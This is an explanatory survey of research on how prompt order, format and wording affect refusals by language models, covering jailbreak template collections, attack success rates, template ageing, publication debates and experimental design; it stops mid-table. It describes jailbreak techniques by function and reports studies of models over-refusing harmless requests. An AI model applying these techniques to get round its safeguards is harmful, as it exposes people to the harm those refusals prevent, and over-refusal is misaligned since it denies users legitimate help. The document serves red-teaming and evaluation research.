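# How prompt layout affects whether language models refuse: jailbreak template collections and controlled studies of order, format and wording

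## What is a refusal, and what are the parts of a prompt?

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines all or part of a request. Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, mostly ones where a full answer could help somebody do harm, and to answer nearly everything else. A prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model. A model may refuse a request when the prompt is arranged one way and answer the same request when it is arranged another way, and it may also refuse harmless requests. Some researchers study how prompts affect refusal by collecting jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for a request, written to make refusal less likely. Others change one feature of a prompt at a time, such as the order of its parts, and count how often the model refuses.

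### How a chat model reads its input

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates it by repeatedly predicting the next token. The model receives a chat as one long string, even though the chat looks like an exchange between two parties. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, says in its programmers' guide *Chat templates* that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens".

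The structure comes from a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate system, user and assistant text. Software adds the markers before the text reaches the model, so most users never see them. System text usually comes first and holds directions on how the model should act. User text is what the person writes, and assistant text is the model's earlier replies. In many models the last marker opens a new assistant turn, and whatever the model writes after it is the answer. If that marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Markers can differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, and the other puts a speaker label before every turn. Either model does much worse with the wrong markers.

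The markers have an effect only because of training. Developers put all their question-and-answer data into the template's format, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and the model learns to treat each role differently. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) describe what it learns in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. System text is authoritative, and training never includes a system prompt that orders bad behaviour. Assistant text shows the model following instructions within limits on harmful output. User text and text returned by tools can contain anything, from harmful requests to typing errors. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested the effect of role alone by placing wrong statements, such as 5 × 16 = 96, under different role markers and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The role affected whether models openly flagged the mistake.

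Some model developers also publish a ranking of the roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked OpenAI's system messages above those of application developers, and developers' messages above users'. Quoted text and tool output carried no authority by default. If two messages of equal rank conflicted, the later one took precedence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, announced a reorganisation of the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them practically similar.

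### How training teaches refusal

A base model is trained to predict huge amounts of text, so it continues whatever text it is given. Developers later train it to refuse, usually in several stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Developers mix ordinary prompts and helpful answers with harmful prompts and refusals. The share of refusals can be small: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that about 5% was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Experimenters do not all keep it that low. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained three base models on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset, or one in five. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the training objective as a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

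L = α · L(harmful) + (1 − α) · L(harmless)

Here L(harmful) penalizes the model for failing to reproduce refusals of harmful prompts, L(harmless) penalizes it for failing to reproduce helpful answers to harmless ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on safety but may make the model less useful.

Preference training often comes next. The model sees pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and so learns which kinds of request warrant refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that training towards refusals written by people inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills, so the developers used refusals that the model had generated itself.

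Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety portion with a fixed 5% weight in the training mixture, covering single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools. When the team enlarged the model it was training for safety from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, on the same data and recipe, false refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7% in relative terms. The pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%, which means the larger model handled those requests slightly worse.

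OpenAI has moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that such training makes a model react to the intent a prompt seems to show. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one request for technical information about pyrotechnics and flatly refused another that asked for the same information in different words. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives each answer a reward of h · s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little because h is low. The model therefore often does best on a risky request by giving general information without the operational detail, or by declining and suggesting something else. In a controlled comparison, a model trained this way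 was safer than a refusal-trained one on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal in 13 open models to one direction in each model's internal activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal.

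### The parts of a prompt

Suppose someone wants a summary of a news report about a new bus route. The prompt contains the report and four other segments. A segment is a part of a prompt with one function.

| Segment | Text | Place in version A | Place in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Summarise the attached news report for someone who has not followed the story. | 1 | 4 |
| Constraints | Use no more than three sentences. Leave out direct quotations. | 2 | 3 |
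| Example | A summary of another story might read: "The museum reopened on Friday after two years of repairs. Entry is free until June." | 3 | 2 |
| Report | (the text of the news report) | 4 | 1 |
| Closing statement | Please write the summary now. | 5 | 5 |

Both versions contain the same words. In version A, the report comes after the instructions. In version B, the report comes first and the task description is near the end, close to where the reply begins. This is a change of layout, which covers the order and placement of segments, their division into turns, and the format in which the task is set. A change of wording would keep the order of version A but replace "Summarise" with a phrase such as "Give the gist of". Most people would read all three prompts as requests for the same thing, a relation called semantic equivalence.

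Layout includes more than order. A demonstration is an example request with its answer, placed before the real request. The writer could send the museum story as an earlier user turn and its summary as an earlier assistant turn, which would give the demonstration the same markers as a real exchange. The writer could instead supply three finished summaries and ask the model to pick one. This format is a forced choice if the prompt offers no way to decline.

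Rearranging a prompt can also change what it means, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of layout. If a user asks for three sentences in one message and one sentence in the next, the later message takes precedence under OpenAI's 2025 document, so swapping the two changes the correct answer. Likewise, a constraint moved into the quoted report loses its authority. A model that responds differently after either change is doing what its developers intended.

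### What counts as a refusal

A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. For example, a model might refuse to summarise a news report on a bombing because the report contains words that also appear in requests the model should refuse, even though summarising the news is harmless. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies the same definition to tasks such as translation and rephrasing, counting a refusal as an error if the task is benign, however sensitive the text. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Reuter and Schulze, 2023) gives an early example, in which ChatGPT at the time refused to answer a sincere question about how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be.

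Reuter and Schulze began with two labels, refused and complied, and ended with eight. Some responses answered a related but more acceptable question, some disputed an assumption in the question, and some gave a disclaimer and then answered. Of the 1,706 responses they used, 346 (20%) were outright rejections. They also counted most of the in-between types as refusals, which brings the total to 646 (38%).

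Partial refusals cause most of this difficulty. XSTest, a test for false refusals whose grading instructions *STAR-1* (2025) reprints, uses the term for any mixture of refusing and complying, such as a response that calls "killing time" at the airport unsafe and then lists ways to do it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to responses that comply but add a disclaimer or an ethical comment. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge a response only by the content it provides, because models sometimes say they refuse and then answer, or say they will answer and then don't. A complete summary of the bombing report with a warning attached is therefore a partial refusal under the second definition but full compliance under the third.

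A model may also decline because it does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats this as a different behaviour from refusing for safety reasons, and the two can interfere with each other in training. Models that learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost much of their general ability, while the opposite order preserved it. A safety study that counts every "I don't know" as a refusal will overstate how cautious a model is.

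### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that a model refuses. A high rate is usually good when the requests are harmful, but when they are harmless, the refusal rate is the rate of false refusal.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model gave harmful help. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. It is tempting to read ASR as whatever remains after the refusals, but a small count shows the error. An evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests. The judge labels 70 responses as refusals, 18 as harmful help and 12 as harmless answers, perhaps because they are too vague to use, or plainly wrong, or about something safer than the request. The refusal rate is 70%. One minus the refusal rate is 30%, yet the ASR is only 18%. When each response gets exactly one of the three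 labels,

ASR = 1 − refusal rate − share of harmless answers

Now the evaluator rearranges the prompts and gets 58 refusals, 18 cases of harmful help and 24 harmless answers. The refusal rate has dropped by 12 points, but the model gives harmful help no more often than before. Reporting only the refusal rate would suggest a safety problem that does not appear in the ASR.

Arditi and colleagues avoided this by scoring refusal and harm separately. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a list of typical phrases, such as an apology, and used a second model to decide whether the content was unsafe. A response can therefore count as both a refusal and unsafe, for instance when it apologises and then helps. Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models they examined contained an apology in early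 2024, compared with between 0 and 4% by early 2026.

### Jailbreaks, templates and prompt injection

The word "template" has two unrelated meanings here. A chat template is neutral formatting applied to every conversation, including harmless ones. A jailbreak template is content that someone puts in a prompt to try to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give.

A jailbreak comes from the person making the request, whereas in prompt injection the instructions come from a third party and reach the model inside material it is processing. If the news report contained a planted sentence telling the model to advertise a product, the person who wanted a summary would be the victim. OpenAI's 2025 document lists harmful instructions from users or developers as one risk and models being misled by text hidden in a website as another. The model should respond to a jailbreak by declining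 or giving only the safe part of an answer, but it should ignore the planted sentence and finish the summary, because a refusal would let the user down.

### Why it matters

Developers often write a prompt once and run it on thousands of documents. If the prompt's layout causes false refusals, the failure recurs with every sensitive document, and the developer may blame the model or the documents before considering the order of the instructions.

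An evaluation that presents each request in only one layout measures refusal only in that layout. Li and colleagues gave the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and the share of full or partial compliance ranged from 8% to 38%. A ranking based on these differences is reliable only if it would hold in other layouts. When the team repeated its collection with 13 models and a partly different set of prompts, the style of the refusals hardly changed (a correlation of 0.977). This suggests that chance variation had little effect on refusal style, but the repeat did not test the effect of layout.

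Ordinary users mostly encounter the problem when a request fails for no obvious reason. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that explained or redirected. In their data, about 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm described the request or its intent as wrong, and they worry that such language could deepen the distress of someone who already feels ashamed.

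## How are collections of jailbreak templates built, combined and used?

People began posting jailbreak templates on Reddit and Discord within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Later they also posted them on websites such as Jailbreak Chat, where visitors voted on which ones worked. In 2023 researchers started turning these posts into datasets, because comparing models fairly requires a fixed set of prompts with labels.

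### From forum posts to datasets

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. About 9% of them (1,405) were jailbreak prompts, which came from 803 user accounts. Most of the writers were apparently amateurs, since 632 accounts posted only one jailbreak prompt, but 28 accounts kept revising their templates for more than 100 days.

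*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used logs of real chatbot conversations instead of forum posts. It kept about 16,850 prompts from two public logs and broke each one into separate techniques, which it calls tactics. It then combined tactics with new requests to make WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses.

Other researchers concentrated on the requests that are inserted into templates. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assembled 313 requests that the major providers all prohibit. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and added a public store of jailbreak prompts. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 published jailbreak methods on 160 requests, in a benchmark now known as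 JailbreakRadar.

| Collection | Size | Origin | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub, from Shen and colleagues | 1,405 jailbreak prompts and 390 requests | Prompts from forums, websites and datasets, 2022–2023; requests written by GPT-4 | Jailbreak or regular, source, date, text group, 13 request topics |
| WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* | 261,534 prompts with responses | Model-written requests combined with tactics from chat logs, 2024 | Harmful or harmless, direct or jailbreak-style |
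| StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues | 313 harmful requests | 70% new, the rest from older sets, 2024 | Six topics |
| JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, plus prompts from four methods | 55% of harmful requests new, the rest from older sets, 2024 | Ten topics, and a judge's label for each stored response |
| JailbreakRadar, from Chu and colleagues | 160 harmful requests and 17 methods | Older sets and model-written requests, screened by hand, 2024 | 16 topics, six groups of methods |

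Researchers still reuse older material. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues took their 50 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520.

### Collecting, cleaning and labelling

How researchers collect prompts affects what they can learn from the collection. Shen and colleagues relied on users' tags on their own posts, and two of them then reviewed the prompts from Reddit. WildTeaming kept a prompt only if a lightly safety-trained model gave a harmful response to it. This filter removes clumsy attempts, but it also prevents researchers from using the collection to measure how often users' attempts fail.

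Collections also need to be checked for duplicates. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a model that handles this one topic well gets credit for it 24 times. Duplicate templates are harder to find because people copy them and change a few lines. Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and sorted the 1,405 prompts into 131 groups. Only 11 of the groups had nine or more members. The WildTeaming team compared tactics by meaning. It had GPT-4 write a definition of each tactic and grouped tactics with similar definitions, which reduced 105,438 tactics to 5,688 clusters.

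Counting edits fails to match templates that do the same thing in different words. Merging templates by meaning can erase the differences in order and format that a study of layout needs to keep.

The next step is to separate the template from the request. In many posts the two run together, so an evaluator who tests the whole text cannot tell whether the template or the request caused a refusal. WildTeaming used GPT-4 to extract the underlying request from each prompt, then list the tactics around it with an excerpt for each. Once the parts are separate, an evaluator can put any request into any template, including a harmless request as a control.

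Telling jailbreak prompts from regular ones was fairly easy for people. Three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts from Shen and colleagues' data, and their agreement was 0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The task may be harder for software, because when the researchers mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character in a game or story.

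Labelling responses is less reliable. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 examples. A rule that looks for typical refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time. The best judge, a large open model with a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues ran one fixed template from 2023 on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 50 requests. The ASR was 72% when measured with a phrase rule, 0% with a trained classifier and 50% with a larger model given written scoring instructions. An ASR stored with a template is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge is recorded too.

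### Grouping templates by function

The large groups of templates that Shen and colleagues found serve a few broad functions. Some assign the model a character to whom the usual rules supposedly do not apply. Others invoke special authority or tell the model to set aside its earlier instructions. Some place the request inside a story or a simulated world, and some control the form or tone of the reply, for instance by asking for two contrasting answers. Other methods disguise the request through encoding or translation, or put demonstrations before it.

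One template often does several of these things. The prompts in the WildTeaming data contained 6.26 tactics on average, so a single label per template would leave out most of what each one does. A set of tags is more useful, especially for studying whether the order of the parts matters.

Chu and colleagues sort jailbreak methods into six groups. Five are defined by how the prompt is produced: by hand, by disguising the request, by automated search, by feedback from earlier attempts, or with a model trained for the purpose. The sixth leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the model's text-generation settings. Several of the automated methods start from handwritten templates and produce prompts that resemble them. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier placed in front of the models, cut the attack success rate of the handwritten templates, and of nearly all the methods derived from them, to about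 zero. Methods that did not start from such templates often got past it. A collection can therefore list many methods but contain only a few distinct kinds of prompt.

### Combination as test coverage

Evaluators combine templates with requests to find out whether a model refuses consistently. Suppose a team has 20 templates and 100 requests, and can arrange the parts of each prompt in 4 orders. Testing everything takes

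20 × 100 × 4 = 8,000 test cases

If the team also combined templates two at a time, it would have 190 pairs and 76,000 cases, counting each pair in only one order. Larger collections quickly become impossible to test in full, so WildTeaming drew two to seven tactics at random for each prompt.

Software testers can run fewer cases by making sure that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Here 2,000 cases are enough. The team pairs each template with each request once and rotates the four orders so that every template and every request appears in all of them. However, the team can then no longer see whether a particular template fails with a particular request in only one order.

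The 8,000 cases are not 8,000 independent observations. Each request appears in 80 of them, and a request that a model finds plainly dangerous will probably get a refusal in most of the 80. Each template appears in 400 cases, and if the model has learned to recognise that template, all 400 may end the same way. Statisticians who work with clustered samples estimate the effective number of observations as

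effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where N is the number of cases, m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. If ρ is 0.2, an assumed value, clustering by request reduces 8,000 cases to about 476. Clustering by template reduces them to about 99. For a conclusion about templates outside the collection, the team really has 20 observations, or fewer if some are copies of others.

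This affects how much evidence a test run with no harmful responses provides. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that such a run needs 458 roughly independent cases to shift the odds tenfold towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. A set of 8,000 cases would be far more than enough if they were roughly independent, but 99 would be too few.

Published sample totals are products of requests, templates and repetitions. Shen and colleagues describe a test set of 107,250 samples, made by combining 390 requests (13 topics × 30 requests) with 55 templates (11 groups × 5 templates) and repeating each combination 5 times. Repetition helps measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, but it adds no new requests or templates.

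A collection will also look more effective as it grows if evaluators report only the best result for each request. Souly and colleagues tested 37 methods on three models from 2023 and 2024, and most of the methods scored poorly on a scale from 0 to 1. When they took the best result for each request, the score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on every model. Some of this increase comes from making more attempts. If each independent attempt has a fixed 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

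### Do combined templates work better than single ones?

Evidence on whether combining jailbreak devices makes them more effective is mixed. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that combined prompts produced at least one harmful response about as often as an earlier automated method, but produced a wider variety of them. In Chu and colleagues' tests, one method that stacks several devices had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.22 across eight models (ranging from 0.04 to 0.74), compared with 0.41 for the same requests without any template. Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between a template's length and its ASR, although people kept writing longer ones.

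One reason may be that a template can make a model less competent as well as less likely to refuse. Souly and colleagues applied the same 37 methods to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. It tended to score worst with the methods that had reduced refusal most. So a combined template may lower the refusal rate without a matching increase in harmful help.

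The stronger reason to combine templates is coverage, since combinations can expose failures that no single template would reveal. Adding a part to a template does not necessarily make it more effective.

### Using combined prompts as training data

The same prompts can be used to train a model to refuse. WildJailbreak has four parts: 50,050 direct harmful requests, 50,050 direct harmless requests that resemble them, 82,728 harmful requests in combined templates, and 78,706 harmless requests in combined templates.

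The WildTeaming team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples, with and without 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. It also trained versions that left out parts of the WildJailbreak data. The table gives three of the results for each version. The first two are from new prompts built the same way as the training data, and the third is from an older collection of forum templates.

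| Safety data used in training | ASR, new combined prompts | False refusal, new combined prompts | ASR, forum templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Harmful parts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Direct requests only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |

The model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless requests in combined templates. It had apparently learned to treat the template itself as a reason to refuse. Adding harmless examples to the training data corrected this, and the model trained on all four parts also did better on the forum templates. Training on direct requests alone gave little protection against combined prompts.

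The last column also shows that, with the full dataset, the ASR was 1.7% on prompts like those used in training but 14.0% on templates from elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the requests in the two tests differ, but it suggests that a developer who tests only on prompts like the training data will underestimate how often other templates succeed.

### Why a collection ages

Public templates can lose their effect quickly. Shen and colleagues tested their 55 main templates on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The average ASR was 0.685 on the March version, 0.671 on the June version and 0.103 on the November version. Without a template, the ASR for the same requests stayed between 0.410 and 0.416, so by November adding an old template made the model less likely to help. The ASR without a template was this high partly because the requests included topics such as legal advice and political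 campaigning, which the model often helped with anyway.

The November version also refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question came inside one of these templates. The sum is harmless, so the model, or a filter around it, must have reacted to the template. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. When they reworded the templates, often several times, the average ASR rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388. Recognizing familiar text therefore explains part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the ASR stayed well below the March level.

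Later models showed the same pattern. Chu and colleagues measured an ASR of at most 0.02 on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 for the three templates with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, against 0.39 for the bare requests. Chao and colleagues tested the site's most popular template and recorded an ASR of 0% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Llama 2 result is the least informative of these, because that model also refused more than 60% of the matching harmless requests. The GPT-4 result does not apply to every version of the model. Chu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.62 for the same template on an earlier version, though with different requests and a different judge.

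Old templates may still matter for small open models. The template that scored 0% on GPT-4 scored 90% on Vicuna, an open model with little safety training. In the 2026 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the fixed template from 2023 scored 50% on Qwen3-8B, while the bare requests scored 0% under the same judge. None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, so the results should not be generalized to them.

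A collection of jailbreak templates becomes less reliable as a test over time because developers can read it too. They may train on its templates or on data derived from them, or add a filter that detects them. This is a good use of a collection, but a high refusal rate might then mean either that the model judges requests well in any setting or only that it has seen these templates before.

An evaluator can partly separate the two explanations by putting harmless requests into the old templates and harmful requests into new ones. A model that merely recognises the old templates will refuse too many of the harmless requests and too few of the harmful ones.

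### Should researchers publish templates?

Chao and colleagues publish their jailbreak prompts for several reasons. The code for most jailbreak methods is already public, the information needed to answer their 100 requests is mostly available through search engines, and developers can train on the prompts to make models safer. They add that other researchers cannot reproduce results when the prompts are secret, and that websites with public collections have disappeared. Before publication, they sent their prompts and results to leading AI companies.

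The argument about search engines is stronger for requests than for templates. A request is for one piece of information, which may well be public already, while a template can be used with any request, including one whose answer is hard to find. Souly and colleagues addressed the risk from requests by choosing only questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's response would not create a new danger.

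The argument about training has better support, since WildJailbreak is open and clearly improved the model trained on it. Publicity may also shorten the time a template keeps working. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their templates on public platforms, to avoid detection. One group of templates took 142 days to reach Reddit.

The main argument for restricted access is that developers cannot fix every model. A company can update the model behind its own service, but not the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Vicuna's 90% shows how well a well-known template can work against a model without good safeguards. Restricted access also keeps a test useful for longer, because developers cannot train on prompts they have never seen.

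These arguments apply to different kinds of material. Publishing requests, function labels, judges and overall results carries little risk and gives other researchers most of what they need to check a study. Templates that developers have already addressed are useful for training. The case for withholding is strongest for new templates that still work, at least until developers have had time to respond, and for a private set that evaluators replace regularly.

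## How can a study separate layout from wording?

A jailbreak template usually changes a prompt's layout and wording at the same time. It adds sentences, moves the request and often specifies the form of the answer. If a model refuses the bare request but answers it inside the template, something in the template caused the change, but the evaluator cannot tell what. To find out, a researcher has to change one feature at a time, or several in a planned pattern, and measure refusal accurately enough to detect the effect.

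### Paired prompts, removals and factorial designs

The simplest design is a pair of prompts that make the same request and differ in one feature. Versions A and B of the bus route prompt are a pair, since they contain the same words in a different order. The researcher makes a pair for every request in the test set and compares the two results within each pair. Some requests are much more alarming than others, but this affects both prompts in a pair equally.

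Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, used pairs of prompts to study requests that mix languages. They split each harmful request into the words that ask for something and the words that describe the harmful content. They translated only the first part in one version and only the second part in the other, using the same language for both and leaving the rest in English. Comparing a translated prompt only with the English original would not have separated the effect of translating that particular part from the effect of translating anything at all.

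A researcher can also remove one segment at a time. For a prompt with six segments, this takes seven versions instead of the 64 needed to test every combination. But removal can miss segments that have the same effect. If either of two warnings is enough to make a model refuse, removing just one of them changes nothing. Removal can also change what the prompt asks for. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) replaced the topic or the action in harmful requests with neutral phrases, or deleted a detail, and measured how often models let the request through. Only 147 of its 296 requests had all three parts, and according to the paper, the edits change the meaning on purpose. Such edits can show which part of a request a model reacts to, but a study of layout should move the segment instead of deleting it.

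To separate layout from wording, a researcher can write each request in several orders and several wordings, then test every order with every wording. This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more features. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses three features with three versions each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditions. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) comes close to separating layout from wording. It tests every combination of conversation length (one turn or several), phrasing (positive or negative) and type of treatment. However, its longer conversations build up from routine questions to risky ones, so they differ from the single-turn prompts in content as well as layout.

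### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher tests two orders and two wordings and gets these refusal rates.

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 70% |
| New order | 80% | 40% |

Changing the order lowers the refusal rate by 10 points with the original wording and by 30 with the new wording, an average of 20. Changing the wording lowers the rate by 20 points in the original order and by 40 in the new order, an average of 30.

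The interaction is the difference between the two effects of order, which is 20 points (30 − 10). The two effects of wording also differ by 20 points (40 − 20). A researcher who tested only single changes would find drops of 10 and 20 points, add them, and predict a refusal rate of 60% for a prompt with both changes, but the actual rate is 40%.

Papers differ in how they use these terms. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages each effect as above. *Compound Prompt Constraints* measures each effect alone against the starting prompt, which would give 10 points for order here instead of 20. It then defines the interaction as the rate with both changes minus the rate the separate effects predict, which here is 40 − (90 − 10 − 20) = −20. Two papers could report different "effects of order" from identical data, so readers need the formula or, better, all four rates.

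The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. The new order cuts the odds of refusal (the chance of refusal divided by the chance of no refusal) by a factor of 2.25 with the original wording and 3.5 with the new, so the interaction is still there but looks smaller. Rates close to 100% also leave little room for differences to show. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the harmful requests in all nine language combinations that Zhou and colleagues tested. These tiny differences might mean that the model handles every version equally well, or only that the requests were too easy to recognise as harmful.

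The researcher tried only one new order and one new wording, so we can't conclude from this table that wording matters more than layout. A milder rewording might have lowered refusal by only 5 points. A general comparison needs samples of reasonable orders and reasonable paraphrases, chosen before anyone sees the results.

### Confounds and how to control them

A confound is something else that changes along with the feature under study, and length is a common one. Zhou and colleagues kept the number of translated parts equal, but in Chinese the part describing the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters and the part asking for something only 5.3. Any difference in refusal could therefore come from the amount of translated text. The usual control is to match the lengths, or to add a version with neutral filler to test whether length alone has an effect. Answer length also needs checking,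 since a judge might mark an answer as harmless only because it was cut off. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, one model hit the limit in 10.0% of its responses, and more often in some language combinations than in others. Raising the limit to 4,096 reduced this to 0.8%.

Changed meaning is harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues had a model check that every version kept the intent of the original request, and dropped a request if any of its nine versions failed. This left 190 of 245 requests, and removed all 28 on copyright and 14 of the 17 on chemical and biological topics. The checker even rejected 24 copyright prompts that were identical to the originals. Such a check is still worth doing, but people should review a sample of its decisions, and the results apply only to the kinds of request that remain. It also helps to ask the tested model to restate the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered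 both parts in 70.4% of the mixed-language prompts, so some of its responses may reflect a failure to understand the prompt.

A new layout may also add instructions. A forced choice, for example, normally tells the model to pick an option, which could affect refusal with or without a list. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, compared seven question formats but acknowledged that the formats also differed in how strongly they instructed the model and how much explanation they asked for, so they do not claim to have isolated a single cause. A study can control for this by putting the same instruction in both layouts or by making the instruction a separate factor.

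The *SameFact* experiment took the second approach with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. It separately varied how the prompt framed the next decision and which actions the agent could choose from, then measured how much a single safety fact changed the agent's choice. Framing the decision as a checkpoint increased the fact's effect by 8.4 to 29.3 points in all six models, whereas the effect of the available actions varied in size and direction. Changing both together would have hidden this difference. The checkpoint version contained several cues, so the result does not show which ones mattered.

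Two equally effective jailbreak methods can appear to differ if one gets more tries per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one method had an ASR of 0.89 and another 0.31. For the higher-scoring method, the original researchers had generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one most likely to count as a success, while the other method got one response per request. The extra tries alone would have raised the first method's ASR.

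A study can correct for this by giving every layout the same number of tries and the same rule for combining them, and by giving the bare request as many tries as the layouts. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They sampled 50 answers to each unmodified request at a very random setting and got an ASR of 0.83. In tests by Chu and colleagues, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 published methods scored 0.88 on the same model.

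### Testing a paired difference

Suppose a team sends 200 harmful requests in two layouts. The model refuses 30 of them only in layout A and 8 only in layout B. It treats the other 162 the same way in both, so they give no information about which layout produces more refusals. The difference in refusal rate is

(30 − 8) / 200 = 11 percentage points

If layout made no difference, each of the 38 requests with mixed results would be equally likely to be refused under either layout. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 8 would then occur about once in 2,100 tries. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates is about 5 to 17 percentage points.

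Pairing makes the estimate of the layout's effect more precise. Suppose a team tests the same 200 requests in both layouts and finds refusal rates of 85% and 74%, with 140 requests refused in both. The margin of error for the 11-point difference is about 6 points. It would be about 8 points if the team had used a different 200 requests for each layout.

A team that makes many comparisons will find some uneven splits by luck. Zhou and colleagues planned six comparisons in their main analysis, and three showed differences of about 5.3 points, with splits of 12 to 2, 13 to 3 and 12 to 2. For each one alone, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance was 0.013 to 0.021, below the usual threshold of 0.05. After correction for the six comparisons, all three values rose to 0.065. A model they added later showed a difference of 13.7 points, with a split of 28 to 2, and that result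 remained well below the threshold after correction. The smaller effects may be real, but the experiment does not establish them.

### Has the model become less careful, or less able to tell?

A change in the refusal rate for harmful requests can mean two things. The model may have become worse at recognising harm, or it may have become readier to answer everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes-or-no judgments, separates the two. It needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Sensitivity d' and criterion c are then

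d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A higher d' means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
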